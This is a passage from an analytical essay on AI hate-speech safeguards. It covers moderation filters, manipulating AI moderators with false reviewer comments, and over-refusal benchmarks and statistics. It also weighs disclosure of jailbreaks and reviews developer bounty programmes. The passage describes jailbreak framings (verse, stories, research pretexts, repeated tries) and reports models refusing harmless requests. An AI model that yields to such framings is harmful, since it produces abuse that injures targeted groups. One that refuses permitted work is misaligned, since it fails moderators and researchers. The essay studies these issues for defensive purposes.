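Timing is another problem. Most chatbots display a reply as they write it, so a filter that checks only the finished text may delete a slur after the user has already read it or taken a screenshot. SENTINEL checks at regular intervals as the model writes, but some text can still appear between checks. It also makes only a limited number of checks, so a long story that turns hateful near the end might go undetected. DoubtProbe holds back the whole reply until it reaches a decision. It runs while the model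 is writing, so the wait depends mainly on which of the two takes longer. For a bot that posts in public, as Grok does on X, a delay of a few seconds makes almost no difference.

### Arguing with an AI moderator

Language models make better filters than word lists because they can consider context and arguments, but this also means people can argue with them. Lu, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (August 2026), using a common social media moderation setup in which a model labels a post, a human reviewer comments, and the model gives a final verdict.

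The fabricated reviewer comments argued for the wrong label. "Whitewashing" comments defended hateful posts, for example as humour, and "smearing" comments claimed that harmless posts contained hidden prejudice. Some comments simply disagreed. Others proposed a different standard for what counts as hate, gave a false explanation of the post, or did both.

On one collection of posts, the most effective comments lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 83.9% to 63.4% and Gemini 2.5's from 84.8% to 43.7%. Gemini's result was worse than random guessing, which would score 50% because accuracy gave hateful and harmless posts equal weight. Disagreement alone lowered Gemini's accuracy to 64.7%. Asking GPT-5.1 to reconsider, without adding an argument, lowered its accuracy further.

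Most of the models were easier to push towards the label "hateful" than towards "normal". Someone who wants to silence a group could exploit this to get its harmless posts removed.

Lu and colleagues also tried several defences on two small open models. Adding a comment that supported the model's first verdict improved overall accuracy the most. On Qwen3-8B, it raised accuracy from 22% to 54%, compared with 76% before the attack. But the model then called nearly everything hateful and judged only 8% of the harmless posts correctly.

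Every comment in the main test was false, but most real reviewers are presumably honest and correct some of the model's mistakes. An operator who made the model ignore reviewers would lose those corrections. An output filter inside a chatbot avoids this trade-off because it can judge each reply once, without taking comments from the user or anyone else. A story or scholarly preface inside the reply may still influence it.

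### Monitoring accounts

Monitoring works best against attackers who try repeatedly. An attacker who can try ten framings, each with an independent 16% chance of working, has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. If the operator suspends the account after three refused attempts, that chance falls to 1 − 0.84³, or about 41%. The attacker can open another account, but that takes time and may require another phone number or payment card.

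Account monitoring has a serious drawback for toxic language, because people who deal with hate speech in their work, such as content moderators, look like the worst offenders. If a chatbot wrongly refuses 10% of a moderator's requests, the moderator will reach three refusals after about 30 requests. An operator could have a person review each account before suspending it, but this is slower and requires staff to read private conversations.

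### How often do harmless requests fail?

Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model could have answered safely and helpfully. The best-known early test, XSTest, consists of 250 handwritten prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) generated such prompts automatically for *OR-Bench*. They had a language model write harmful requests and rewrite each one as five harmless ones, then kept those that a panel of three models judged safe. This produced 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including hate. A harder subset contains prompts that several leading models refused.

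Jordan's results from August 2026 show how much the answer depends on the test. FalseReject is another recent collection of harmless but alarming prompts.

| Model | XSTest (%) | OR-Bench, hard subset (%) | FalseReject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, model only | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, with input filter | 1.6 | 23.6 | 28.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
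| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

XSTest is now too easy to be informative. The harder tests probably exaggerate how often models refuse harmless prompts, because their prompts are designed to provoke refusals. Some of those refusals may be right. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of their 80,000 prompts, or about 1,400, could be toxic. The hard subset has only about 1,300 prompts, and it probably contains a higher share of toxic ones because it was selected from prompts that good models refuse.

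Among 32 models from 2023 and 2024, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The trade-off looks weaker in newer models. Gemini 3 Flash refused 94.9% of the harmful prompts in StrongREJECT, close to Haiku 4.5's 97.8%, but refused far fewer harmless ones. On HarmBench the gap was wider, with Gemini 3 Flash refusing 82.2% and Haiku 4.5 refusing 98.4%. These prompts are plain requests, so the results don't show how much resistance to disguised requests a model loses when it refuses fewer harmless ones.

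Even a low false-alarm rate can affect many people, because most messages are harmless. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are attacks, and a filter catches 90 of them but wrongly stops 2% of the rest. It would stop about 2,000 harmless messages, or about 22 for every attack it catches.

### Who pays for over-refusal?

No study cited here measured how often current models refuse novelists. The nearest evidence is an audit of OpenAI's moderation system, which flagged more television violence than the programmes' age ratings would suggest. The audit tested a filter rather than a writing assistant, and violence rather than hate, but writing assistants probably also block villains' hateful speeches too often.

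The closest figure for how often models refuse historians comes from *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). Dai, Lurie and colleagues asked models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek, to repeat Wikipedia text on more than 400 social issues, and refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. The rate may well be higher for the pamphlets and speeches that a historian of racism has to quote, because Wikipedia's summaries are mild by comparison. Refusal rates can also change without notice, as in August 2025, when GPT-4.1's refusals of text about Israel rose substantially with no announced change in policy.

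Models sometimes refuse to make hateful text less hateful, which is a problem for moderators. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts politely. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the dataset. These figures count replies that rewrote the post but added a lecture as refusals. The models are small or old (GPT-4o mini is typical), so newer ones may do better.

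The models also refused posts attacking people for their nationality at 1.63 times the overall rate, compared with 1.49 times for religion and 0.81 times for gender. A platform that used such a model to clean up comments would therefore protect some groups less well than others. Translating the English posts into Chinese before the rewriting cut refusals from 11.8% to 1.1%, which suggests that the models were reacting to the wording and ignoring the purpose of the task.

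Refusals also cause researchers to lose data. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a study of how AI editing changes people's opinions, used models to edit real posts and had to discard the cases in which a model refused. Some of the refused posts contained hate speech or other offensive language, so the remaining sample may make the debate look more polite than it was.

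The problem is several years old. Jin and colleagues wanted hateful messages to test hate speech detectors for weaknesses. Llama 2 largely declined to write anything related to hate speech. They told GPT-3.5 that the messages were for research so that it wouldn't refuse, and it cooperated. The resulting 4,731 messages revealed the gaps in HateBERT described above. Those gaps would have been harder to find if every model had behaved like Llama 2.

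Jin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a true explanation, but an attacker can type the same one. They planned a stricter check for access to their dataset, with a request form and a review of each applicant's intended use.

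## Should researchers publish the prompts that work?

Researchers who find a working jailbreak can publish it, keep it secret, or share it through a request form like the one Jin and colleagues planned. The case for secrecy is weaker for toxic language than for weapons, because people can easily get abusive text elsewhere and one more successful attack usually does limited damage. But the same framing often elicits both toxic language and weapons information, so a prompt that has only produced insults isn't necessarily safe to publish.

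### What researchers can release

A jailbreak study produces plain requests, framings, replies and success rates, and researchers can publish some of these without the others. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *ClearHarm*, released a set of plain questions about weapons and similar threats for anyone to download. Well-defended models refuse most such questions, so the list alone is of very little use to an attacker and is less sensitive than the framings.

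| What the researchers publish | What other researchers can do | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompts | Repeat the test exactly | Text to copy and paste |
| A description of the method | Build a similar test | An idea they have to develop themselves |
| Success rates only | Compare models, without checking the figures | A guide to the weakest models |
| Prompts on request | Repeat the test, with permission | Little, unless one of them gets permission |
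| Prompts after repair | Repeat the test on the old models, if these are still available | Prompts that may still work on other models |

Withholding the exact prompt does much more to prevent people from copying some attacks than others. An optimised string is useless without its exact characters, but a person can often rebuild a framing from a one-sentence description. For example, the title of the poetry study states its central idea.

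### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to compare these options. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of the model, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Critics of the decision borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after warning the vendor. A team at the University of Washington published Grover, a model designed to write fake news, arguing that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released their version to show that holding it back was futile.

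Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a piece of research increases or reduces misuse overall. How much publication helps attackers depends on how many would have found the knowledge anyway and how many of the rest can apply it. It most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use an idea but not to discover it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about the problem, how many people will work on it, whether a good solution exists and how hard that solution is to spread.

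These tests favor disclosing software flaws. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits instead, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, and nobody can patch those. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication reduces security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of open science, so a finding that publication reduces security doesn't settle whether to publish.

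Jailbreaks fall between these two cases. A developer can change a hosted model or its filters centrally, much as a company fixes its website. But the change rarely removes the whole weakness, and it doesn't affect copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

Shevlane and Dafoe give no formula, but a simple one shows how their factors interact. Suppose publication multiplies the number of people using an attack by *m*. It also leads to a repair, which takes *r* days out of a period of *T* days and leaves a share *s* of the attacks working. Without publication, there is no repair. Publishing then reduces misuse over the whole period if

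$$m\left[\frac{r}{T} + s\left(1-\frac{r}{T}\right)\right] < 1$$

Suppose *m* is 10 and the repair takes one month of a year. If the repair is complete, the left side is 0.83, so publishing helps. If 5% of the attacks still work afterwards, the left side is 1.29, so publishing does harm. But if most attackers already have other means, so that *m* is only 1.1, publishing helps even if 80% of the attacks survive the repair, because the left side is then 0.90.

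These numbers are made up, and the formula leaves out private reporting, which might lead to the same fix without attracting new attackers. On security grounds alone, then, the case for publishing full prompts depends on developers ignoring private reports, or on people outside those companies needing the prompts for their own defences.

The paper touches on toxic text only in an appendix about unintended harm. It suggests that researchers who build a text generator prone to profanity could delay publishing it until they have solved the problem. That is good advice for people who control the model, but someone who finds a jailbreak in another company's model can't fix it themselves.

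### What attackers gain

The most obvious reason to withhold a prompt is that people could use it the same day. Publishing it hardly helps organised hate groups, because they can run uncensored models. It is more useful to a casual user with a grudge, who may paste in a ready-made prompt but wouldn't develop a framing from a research paper. It also helps anyone who wants a particular company's chatbot to write the abuse. Publishing exact prompts therefore adds much more to the risk from toxic text than describing them in general terms.

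The premise is stronger for weapons and hacking, because attackers in those areas need accurate technical help that a small uncensored model may not be able to give, and a single success could do enormous damage. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that higher stakes magnify both the harms and the benefits of disclosure, so it is also more valuable to fix the flaw that a weapons prompt exploits. That favours telling the developer quickly, but it doesn't require publishing the prompt.

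Another argument for secrecy is that a prompt written for one model often works on others, including when the goal is toxic text. Verse and the humanities rewrites both worked on models from many developers without tailoring. If a researcher publishes a prompt after one developer has fixed its model, the prompt may still work on a competitor's chatbot.

A bigger concern is that a method that elicits toxic language may also work for more dangerous topics. The humanities benchmark used the same five forms for hate and for weapons, and most of the models failed on both. A researcher who has found a way to elicit insults should therefore test it with weapons questions on several models before publishing it. If it works there too, the researcher should take the same precautions as for a weapons jailbreak. Methods don't always transfer, since the newer Claude models resisted all the disguised weapons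 requests but failed on some of those about hate.

Shevlane and Dafoe also advise researchers to judge both a paper and the line of work it belongs to. Some people dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because its output was hard to steer, but researchers soon began to solve that problem.

The third argument is that developers may fix the weakness slowly or only partly. Federico Pierucci, one of the poetry researchers, told DW (*AI language models duped by poems*, 2025) that people can rewrite a text in infinitely many ways, and that not all versions will look as alarming as the original. Consistent with this, Claude Haiku 4.5's resistance to verse didn't fully carry over to the humanities rewrites. If developers can block particular prompts but not the general method, publishing those prompts does less for defence, though keeping them secret also protects less because attackers can write their own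 versions.

Many people would find prompts that work without reading any research. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* collected tactics that ordinary chatbot users were already using. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, independent discovery is likely, so publishing common framings does less harm.

They reject the related argument that publishing does no harm because another research group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasoned this way, nobody would hold anything back. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

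### What defenders gain

Replication is a stronger reason to publish prompts in research on toxic language than in research on weapons, because rewriting a request for hate speech can more easily remove its harmful goal. Readers can notice this only if they see the rewritten prompt, and without that check the success rate for hate speech is hard to interpret.

Access on request can meet this need, provided that the researchers also approve requests from their critics. An independent archive or a safety institute could review the requests instead, so that a team wouldn't control who checks its own work.

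The argument that publication helps developers build defences is weaker. Large developers already have plenty of jailbreak examples and can generate more with their own models. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about platforms such as Facebook, which are often the defenders most likely to discover a research insight themselves. The prompts are more useful to smaller organisations, such as a company that makes a reading app and wants to know whether a child could get it to produce abuse. That company probably couldn't write a good test itself, but it could use a published one.

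Publishing the prompts can also put pressure on developers to fix the flaw. This pressure could make more of a difference for toxic language than for weapons. Developers already have strong reasons to fix a flaw that helps people make weapons, but they may leave a flaw unfixed for months if it produces only insults. However, publishing success rates for named models may create enough pressure without the prompts, especially if an outside group has confirmed the rates.

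Informing the public doesn't require publishing the prompts either. A school choosing a chatbot needs to know how often it produces hate speech and how bad the results are. A prompt that elicits hate speech would be more useful to pupils who want to misuse the chatbot than to the school.

### From secret poems to a public benchmark

Icaro Lab withheld its prompts at first, then published them within six months. In November 2025, it released the poetry study without the attack poems and printed a harmless verse about baking a cake to illustrate their form. The lab told WIRED that the real poems were too dangerous to share, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. It said it was being cautious because the technique was "probably easier than one might think". Matteo Prandi, another of the researchers, similarly told The Verge that the poems were something "that almost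 everybody can do", a remark Landymore quotes in *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*.

If almost anybody can write a working poem, keeping the originals secret protects little once the idea is public. The lab could reply that many people wouldn't bother. That is a fair reason to withhold the 20 hand-written poems, which concerned weapons, hacking and other serious dangers, but a weaker reason to withhold the poems about hate, which a language model produced from an existing set of requests.

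On November 28, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to the decision to withhold the poems. In *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, a short post on his blog Schneier on Security, he wrote, "They should release their data," but gave no argument. His position fits the traditions of computer security, which Shevlane and Dafoe warn against applying to AI without checking whether their assumptions hold.

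Schneier had a good case on replication, however. Queiroz soon complained that nobody had independently repeated the study. A commenter on Schneier's post also pointed out that most of the researchers were associated with DexAI, a company that sells services for ethical AI. The commenter cited the critic David Gerard's description of the paper as an advertisement. A commercial interest makes outside checks more valuable, even though it doesn't make the results wrong.

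The lab kept to its policy in January 2026. For *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), its researchers tested 26 models with short stories that concealed requests about weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control over AI. They released neither the prompts nor the replies. Researchers with a legitimate scientific interest could ask for "controlled access", which the lab would grant case by case at its sole discretion. According to the paper, the method it describes is enough for qualified professionals to reproduce the experiment. A capable attacker could presumably do the same, since the paper includes a version of the template with the harmful content removed.

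Keeping the prompts secret made it harder to check the results. The average success rate was 71.3%, but one table gives essentially the same average for all 40 stories, while others give it for the ten that worked best. The researchers also predicted that the stories would succeed more often than plain versions of the same requests, but they report no results for those. Anyone with the prompts could run the missing comparison and find out which stories the average covers.

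Three months later, the lab did release a dataset. Galisai and colleagues' paper on the humanities benchmark links to a public code repository in a footnote but does not discuss the risks of releasing it. Prandi told PC Gamer (*AI is 10 to 20 times more likely to help you build*, 2026) that the team had contacted the developers about the weaknesses, received no response, and so "decided to make them respond" by releasing the dataset. The benchmark includes stories of the same type as those the lab withheld in January, although a language model wrote the new ones.

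PC Gamer reports that the repository contains 3,600 prompts, but Galisai and colleagues count 7,047 items in the benchmark. Their count is close to 7,200, the total for 1,200 plain requests and five rewrites of each. The public version may therefore contain only about half of the benchmark, though neither source explains the difference.

The release seems to include working material. Inspect Evals' *AHB*, a page in a UK government collection of AI tests, gives commands for downloading the repository and running the benchmark on a model. It refers users to the repository for the dataset and scoring program. The collection lists the benchmark as an external project, with an instruction to review the code before running it.

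Unanswered private reports are the best justification for releasing prompts, although only Prandi's account of the lack of response is public. Even so, the lab could have published the prompts about hate and made those about weapons available only on request. PC Gamer printed one of the weapons prompts in full, bringing it to people who would never open a code repository.

Publishing may also make the benchmark less useful. Prandi told PC Gamer that models do well on plain requests partly because developers train them on public datasets. Developers could now train on the rewritten prompts too, which would improve the models' scores but might not help them resist requests disguised in other ways. If the lab has kept some prompts private, it can check for this by comparing results on the public and private ones.

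### Two other decisions about what to withhold

In 2024, a participant in an AI safety course published a guide to getting chatbots to swear. The method worked on four of the seven models in the author's table, including two versions of ChatGPT. Variants had also produced sexual content and information about poisons. The author left those variants out of the guide and removed the doses from screenshots of the replies about poisons.

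This was a sensible ranking of the outputs, since a chatbot that swears at a willing user harms almost nobody. It was less clearly a safe way to divide the methods, because the dangerous variants were based on the published one, and a reader of the guide may have been able to recreate them with little extra work. The tests were also informal, with no success rates to show how reliably any version worked.

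In 2026, an independent researcher took a stricter approach, publishing test results for a universal jailbreak for weapons and hacking but withholding the prompt. The researcher tested it on 23 models from seven developers, using the 179 questions in ClearHarm, and reported the results for each model. It drew fully harmful answers to 84–100% of the questions on the nine most vulnerable models and to none on the newest Claude models.

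The published account names the general techniques behind the jailbreak, all of which were already public, but leaves out how they fit together. It reports which parts of the prompt mattered most but identifies them only by number. AI safety institutes and affected developers can ask for a fuller version. The researcher acknowledged that publishing results by model might direct attackers to the weakest models, but decided that informing the public and pressuring developers justified the risk.

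There was some reason to pressure developers, because some fixed the flaw after private warnings but others kept releasing new models without addressing it. Secrecy also offered limited protection, since someone else independently published a jailbreak using similar techniques shortly after the researcher developed this one.

The researcher nearly made the prompt public by accident. They had planned to release some research software, then found that a few hours of changes could turn one of its prompts into the jailbreak. Teams that study toxic language could make the same mistake with a program that generates hateful examples for training classifiers. They should check what else the program can produce before they release it.

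Publishing the full prompt would have been easier to defend, though still somewhat risky, if the prompt had produced only racist abuse. But in an informal test, the researcher changed the jailbreak so that a model gave seriously harmful advice to a distressed user who had asked for nothing harmful. A hostile app developer could use a ready-made prompt this way on many people at once.

### Printing what the models wrote

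Researchers also have to decide whether to print the models' replies. In a study of weapons, they can show that a model complied by quoting the opening of its answer and leaving out the quantities someone would need to build the weapon. Removing the harmful details works badly for hate speech, because the abusive words are the evidence. The poetry study, for example, quotes no replies from its hate category, so readers can't judge how hateful they were.

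A paper can quote a hateful reply without endorsing it, and the quotation gives an attacker almost no help. But it can still upset readers, especially members of the group it insults, so many papers on toxic language begin with a content warning. The warning is of limited use if the examples are scattered throughout the text, because readers who want to avoid them have to skip the whole paper. It is better to describe the replies in the main text and put the quotations in an appendix. The 2024 guide took a step in this direction with a note that readers could skip its explicit screenshots.

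Some researchers replace letters in slurs with asterisks. This makes the text less harsh, but readers can usually still work out the word. Masking doesn't help with implicit toxicity, which contains no slurs. A paper about polite contempt has to print at least a few complete sentences so that readers can judge whether the labels are right.

Annotators can't skip the examples, because their job is to read them. Wen and colleagues trained a classifier partly on 4,000 toxic replies with human labels. If three people read each reply, they would read abusive text 12,000 times in total. Research teams can tell annotators in advance what the work involves, limit their hours, and let them stop without losing pay. They can also report these arrangements, so that readers know how annotators made the labels and what the work demanded of them.

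Accurate labelling can conflict with protecting annotators. A panel without Jewish members may miss antisemitic insinuations, but the people best able to recognise them are also the most likely to be hurt by reading them. Annotators can read less abuse if a judge model sorts the replies first and they label all the doubtful ones but only a sample of the obviously hateful ones. They should also label many of the replies that the judge classifies as safe, because those labels are needed to correct the success rate and the replies are mostly harmless to read.

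## Where can a researcher report such a flaw, and what happens next?

A researcher who finds a framing that reliably elicits hate speech can tell the developer, but probably not through its paid programme for reporting security flaws. Most large developers exclude jailbreaks from their public bounty programmes, and OpenAI gives "rude language" as an example of a result that doesn't qualify. The researcher will usually have to use a general safety inbox or a feedback button, and may never learn whether anyone read the report.

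### How coordinated disclosure works for software

Suppose a researcher finds that a clinic's booking program lets strangers read patients' records. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor privately, and they agree on an embargo, a period of perhaps a few months in which neither publishes the details. The vendor finds the faulty code, writes a patch and sends it to customers. A public advisory then lists the affected versions and the steps to update.

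If several companies use the same faulty code, a coordinator can warn them all. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a similar system for AI in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. They argued that efforts to hold AI developers to account had relied on periodic audits, with no structured way to report problems users found after a system's release.

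### Why a framing attack fits this process badly

The developer can respond to a framing attack by retraining the model, adding a filter or changing the model's instructions, since there is no faulty line of code to fix. Any of these changes may stop the reported prompt but miss a reworded one.

It's therefore hard to say when a repair is finished. If a fix cuts a framing's success rate from 60% to 6%, an attacker who gets ten independent tries still has about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. In a software advisory, a vendor can tell people to install the new version, but an honest advisory about a framing would have to include the remaining success rate.

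The same framing may also work on other companies' models, which one developer's fix doesn't protect. In 2025, a researcher reported a jailbreak based on a fictional scenario to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). According to its advisory, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), almost identical wording worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. CERT/CC notified most of the developers on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, then published the advisory on April 25, which gave most developers 50 days' warning and X 17.

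The advisory gives little detail about what the developers did. It mentions statements and changes from various vendors but prints only DeepSeek's statement, which called the problem "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural vulnerability. It also names DeepSeek among the affected services in one place and marks it "not affected" in another. It lists the status of the other six companies as "unknown". Still, CERT/CC got the report to seven companies, which would have been hard for one researcher. SC Media reports that in an earlier case, a researcher turned to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly.

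### What the bounty programmes accept

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bounties for jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), for example, a single prompt had to get answers to ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Researchers have to apply to these bounties and sign a confidentiality agreement. The bounties don't cover methods that elicit only racist abuse.

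Anthropic has a more open programme for jailbreaks that elicit hacking help from Claude Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly forced the suspension of access to Fable 5 over its hacking abilities. But pressure doesn't always have that effect. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, was heavily criticised for Grok's posts praising Hitler, yet it still excludes "model issues" from its bounty programme.

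The developers' bounty rules mostly exclude such flaws. OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems in March, but it excludes jailbreaks and general breaches of content policy that have no demonstrable safety or abuse impact. Anthropic's security bounty policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, and asks researchers to report them by email instead. Google's AI bounty also excludes jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Meta requires a bug to create a security or privacy risk, which an insulting reply rarely does.

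Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* offers a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are therefore too pessimistic when they write that researchers outside the bounty programmes have no safe way to send a developer a weapons jailbreak.

The table shows where a report of toxic text would go at four developers.

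| Developer | Route | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A form for reporting content | Uncertain |
| Google | A "thumbs-down" button, or a legal form if the text is unlawful | No acknowledgement from the button, and no promise of action from the form |
| Anthropic | An email address for safety issues, or a form for content that breaks its rules or local law | Uncertain, since the promise to reply within three business days appears in the security bounty policy |
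| SpaceXAI | An email address for safety issues | An automated reply, judging by two published cases |

Even these routes can be confusing. Anthropic's bounty policy gives one email address for jailbreaks, and its voluntary commitments page gives another. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that many researchers who study AI flaws didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

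Researchers can also report a jailbreak to 0DIN, an outside bounty programme run by Mozilla. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails and $15,000 for extracting its weights. If the toxic reply came from an airline's chatbot, the airline should hear about it first, because it can change the bot's instructions or take it offline.

Toxic text is more likely to qualify for a bounty when it harms someone other than the attacker. OpenAI's safety bounty covers hostile text that hijacks another person's agent and makes it do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. A hidden message that makes a company's agent post racist abuse might qualify, but the same abuse shown only to the person who asked for it would not. Under its bounty rules of late 2024, Microsoft also typically paid nothing for content that only the attacker saw.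 This distinction is sensible, but it leaves out cases where a user copies the abuse into a message to someone else.

### Confidentiality and self-graded severity

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to the confidentiality agreements. OpenAI's covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Participants in Anthropic's weapons programme cannot disclose even fixed jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent. A researcher who finds that the same method works on a competitor's model may therefore be unable to warn the competitor.

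When OpenAI finds flaws in other companies' software, its policy gives it more freedom. It may sometimes inform bodies such as CERT/CC without the vendor's consent.

The developers also decide how serious each jailbreak is, often using criteria they don't publish. They have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and even with those contacts he finds that developers dispute severity and set their own timetables for repairs. Gleave and Barton-Cooper provide useful first-hand evidence, but both have an interest in the outcome. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and an independent grading system might well create work for organisations like FAR.AI.

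They also suggest that fear of lawsuits may lead developers to ignore reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk could help plaintiffs prove negligence. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, a position it later abandoned. The testimony shows that OpenAI worried about liability, but not that anybody ignored a report because of it.

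### The case for the developers' approach

Google says a bounty programme exists to bring in security reports quickly and reward them promptly, while content problems need long-term work by people from several disciplines. It prefers reports made inside the product because they can include the conversation, the model used and other technical details. This is reasonable for a single toxic reply, because the reviewer needs the conversation to tell a slur in a history lesson from an insult, and a user can send the conversation with a click.

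The button works badly for reporting a method because it has no place to explain that one framing works on many requests, or how often. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that repairs must be slow, arguing that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. That may be true of close variants, but MEMBRANE, the filter that learns from collected attacks, was much less reliable against unfamiliar types.

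Cost is another reason to exclude toxic text from reward programmes. Suppose a developer paid $500 for every disguised request that produced hate speech, and its model failed on 16% of disguised requests, as the best-defended model did in the humanities test. Someone who automatically generated 1,000 requests could claim $80,000. Anthropic's security programme pays only once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, but it's hard to tell whether a ballad and a sermon that elicit the same hate speech do so because of the same underlying flaw.

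Google (2023) gave a further reason in its earlier bounty rules. They excluded harmful things that people could already do with other tools, and that exclusion easily covers writing abusive text.

There is also a good case for an embargo. The developer, and other developers whose models have the same weakness, need time to reproduce the attack and test a repair before casual abusers can copy the prompt. This justifies only a temporary embargo, but some current agreements have no end date. Since repairing a model against a framing has no clear end either, a fixed date seems better than a promise to wait until the developer has solved the problem.

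Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which agreements would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers. For toxic language, the general description should include the attack's success rate before and after the fix.

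### When OpenAI answered the BBC

A 2026 case involving images rather than text suggests that press attention can get a developer to act faster than a private report can. In early May, Mindgard, a British company that sells AI security testing, found that a small change to a popular joke prompt made ChatGPT produce graphic sexual and violent pictures.

Mindgard reported this to OpenAI in May and had apparently received no response when it published its findings on June 22, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026). After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had investigated and added protections, IBTimes UK reports.

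According to Malwarebytes, OpenAI replied to the BBC after June 22, but TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) described the new protections on June 19 and credited the BBC for the story. OpenAI therefore seems to have answered the journalists before the researchers. The timing doesn't prove that the BBC's call caused the repair, because OpenAI may have been working on one anyway.

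The repair was partial. Mindgard said small changes to the prompt still worked, and guessed that OpenAI had added a simple filter. Something similar had happened with an earlier image jailbreak, which Mindgard reported on January 28 and published on February 19. OpenAI said it had fixed that problem, but Mindgard bypassed the fix by adjusting the prompt.

The joke prompt also worked on Grok. Mindgard sent a report to SpaceXAI's safety address on June 12, received an automated reply the same day, and published *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* on July 14. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had sent the same address evidence that Grok would give instructions for a chemical weapon, and he too received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on either report without telling the sender. But since the chemical weapon report got no personal reply, a report of racist abuse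 probably won't get one either.

When journalists tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. A developer who tries a reported prompt only a few times could therefore wrongly conclude that it doesn't work. Researchers should report how many times they tried the framing and the baseline prompt, and how often each worked. Longpre and colleagues add that developers need to know the exact model version and whether the tester reached it through a website, an API or another company's product.

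### Legal protection for testers

Testing a model for hate speech means trying to make it break its developer's rules, so testers may lose their accounts or, in principle, face legal action. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre trace their project to their research community, which began arguing about two years earlier that good-faith testers of AI deserve legal protection. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and other researchers, recommended that testers submit flaw reports and that developers set up programmes to receive them and offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test responsibly.

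Companies' existing promises of legal protection for researchers fit reports of toxic language poorly. Anthropic promises in its security policy not to take legal action over research that follows the policy, but the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, so a tester can't be sure that the promise applies. Meta offers protection to people who report a security issue and comply with its terms, and it alone decides whether they have complied.

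A researcher seems unlikely to be sued over a few hateful paragraphs, but is more likely to lose an account, because account monitoring can flag the testing as harassment. A useful safe harbour would let testers register an account in advance and appeal if the developer suspends it. The safe harbour couldn't protect them from prosecution in countries where producing some kinds of hate speech is a crime.

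### One report for many developers

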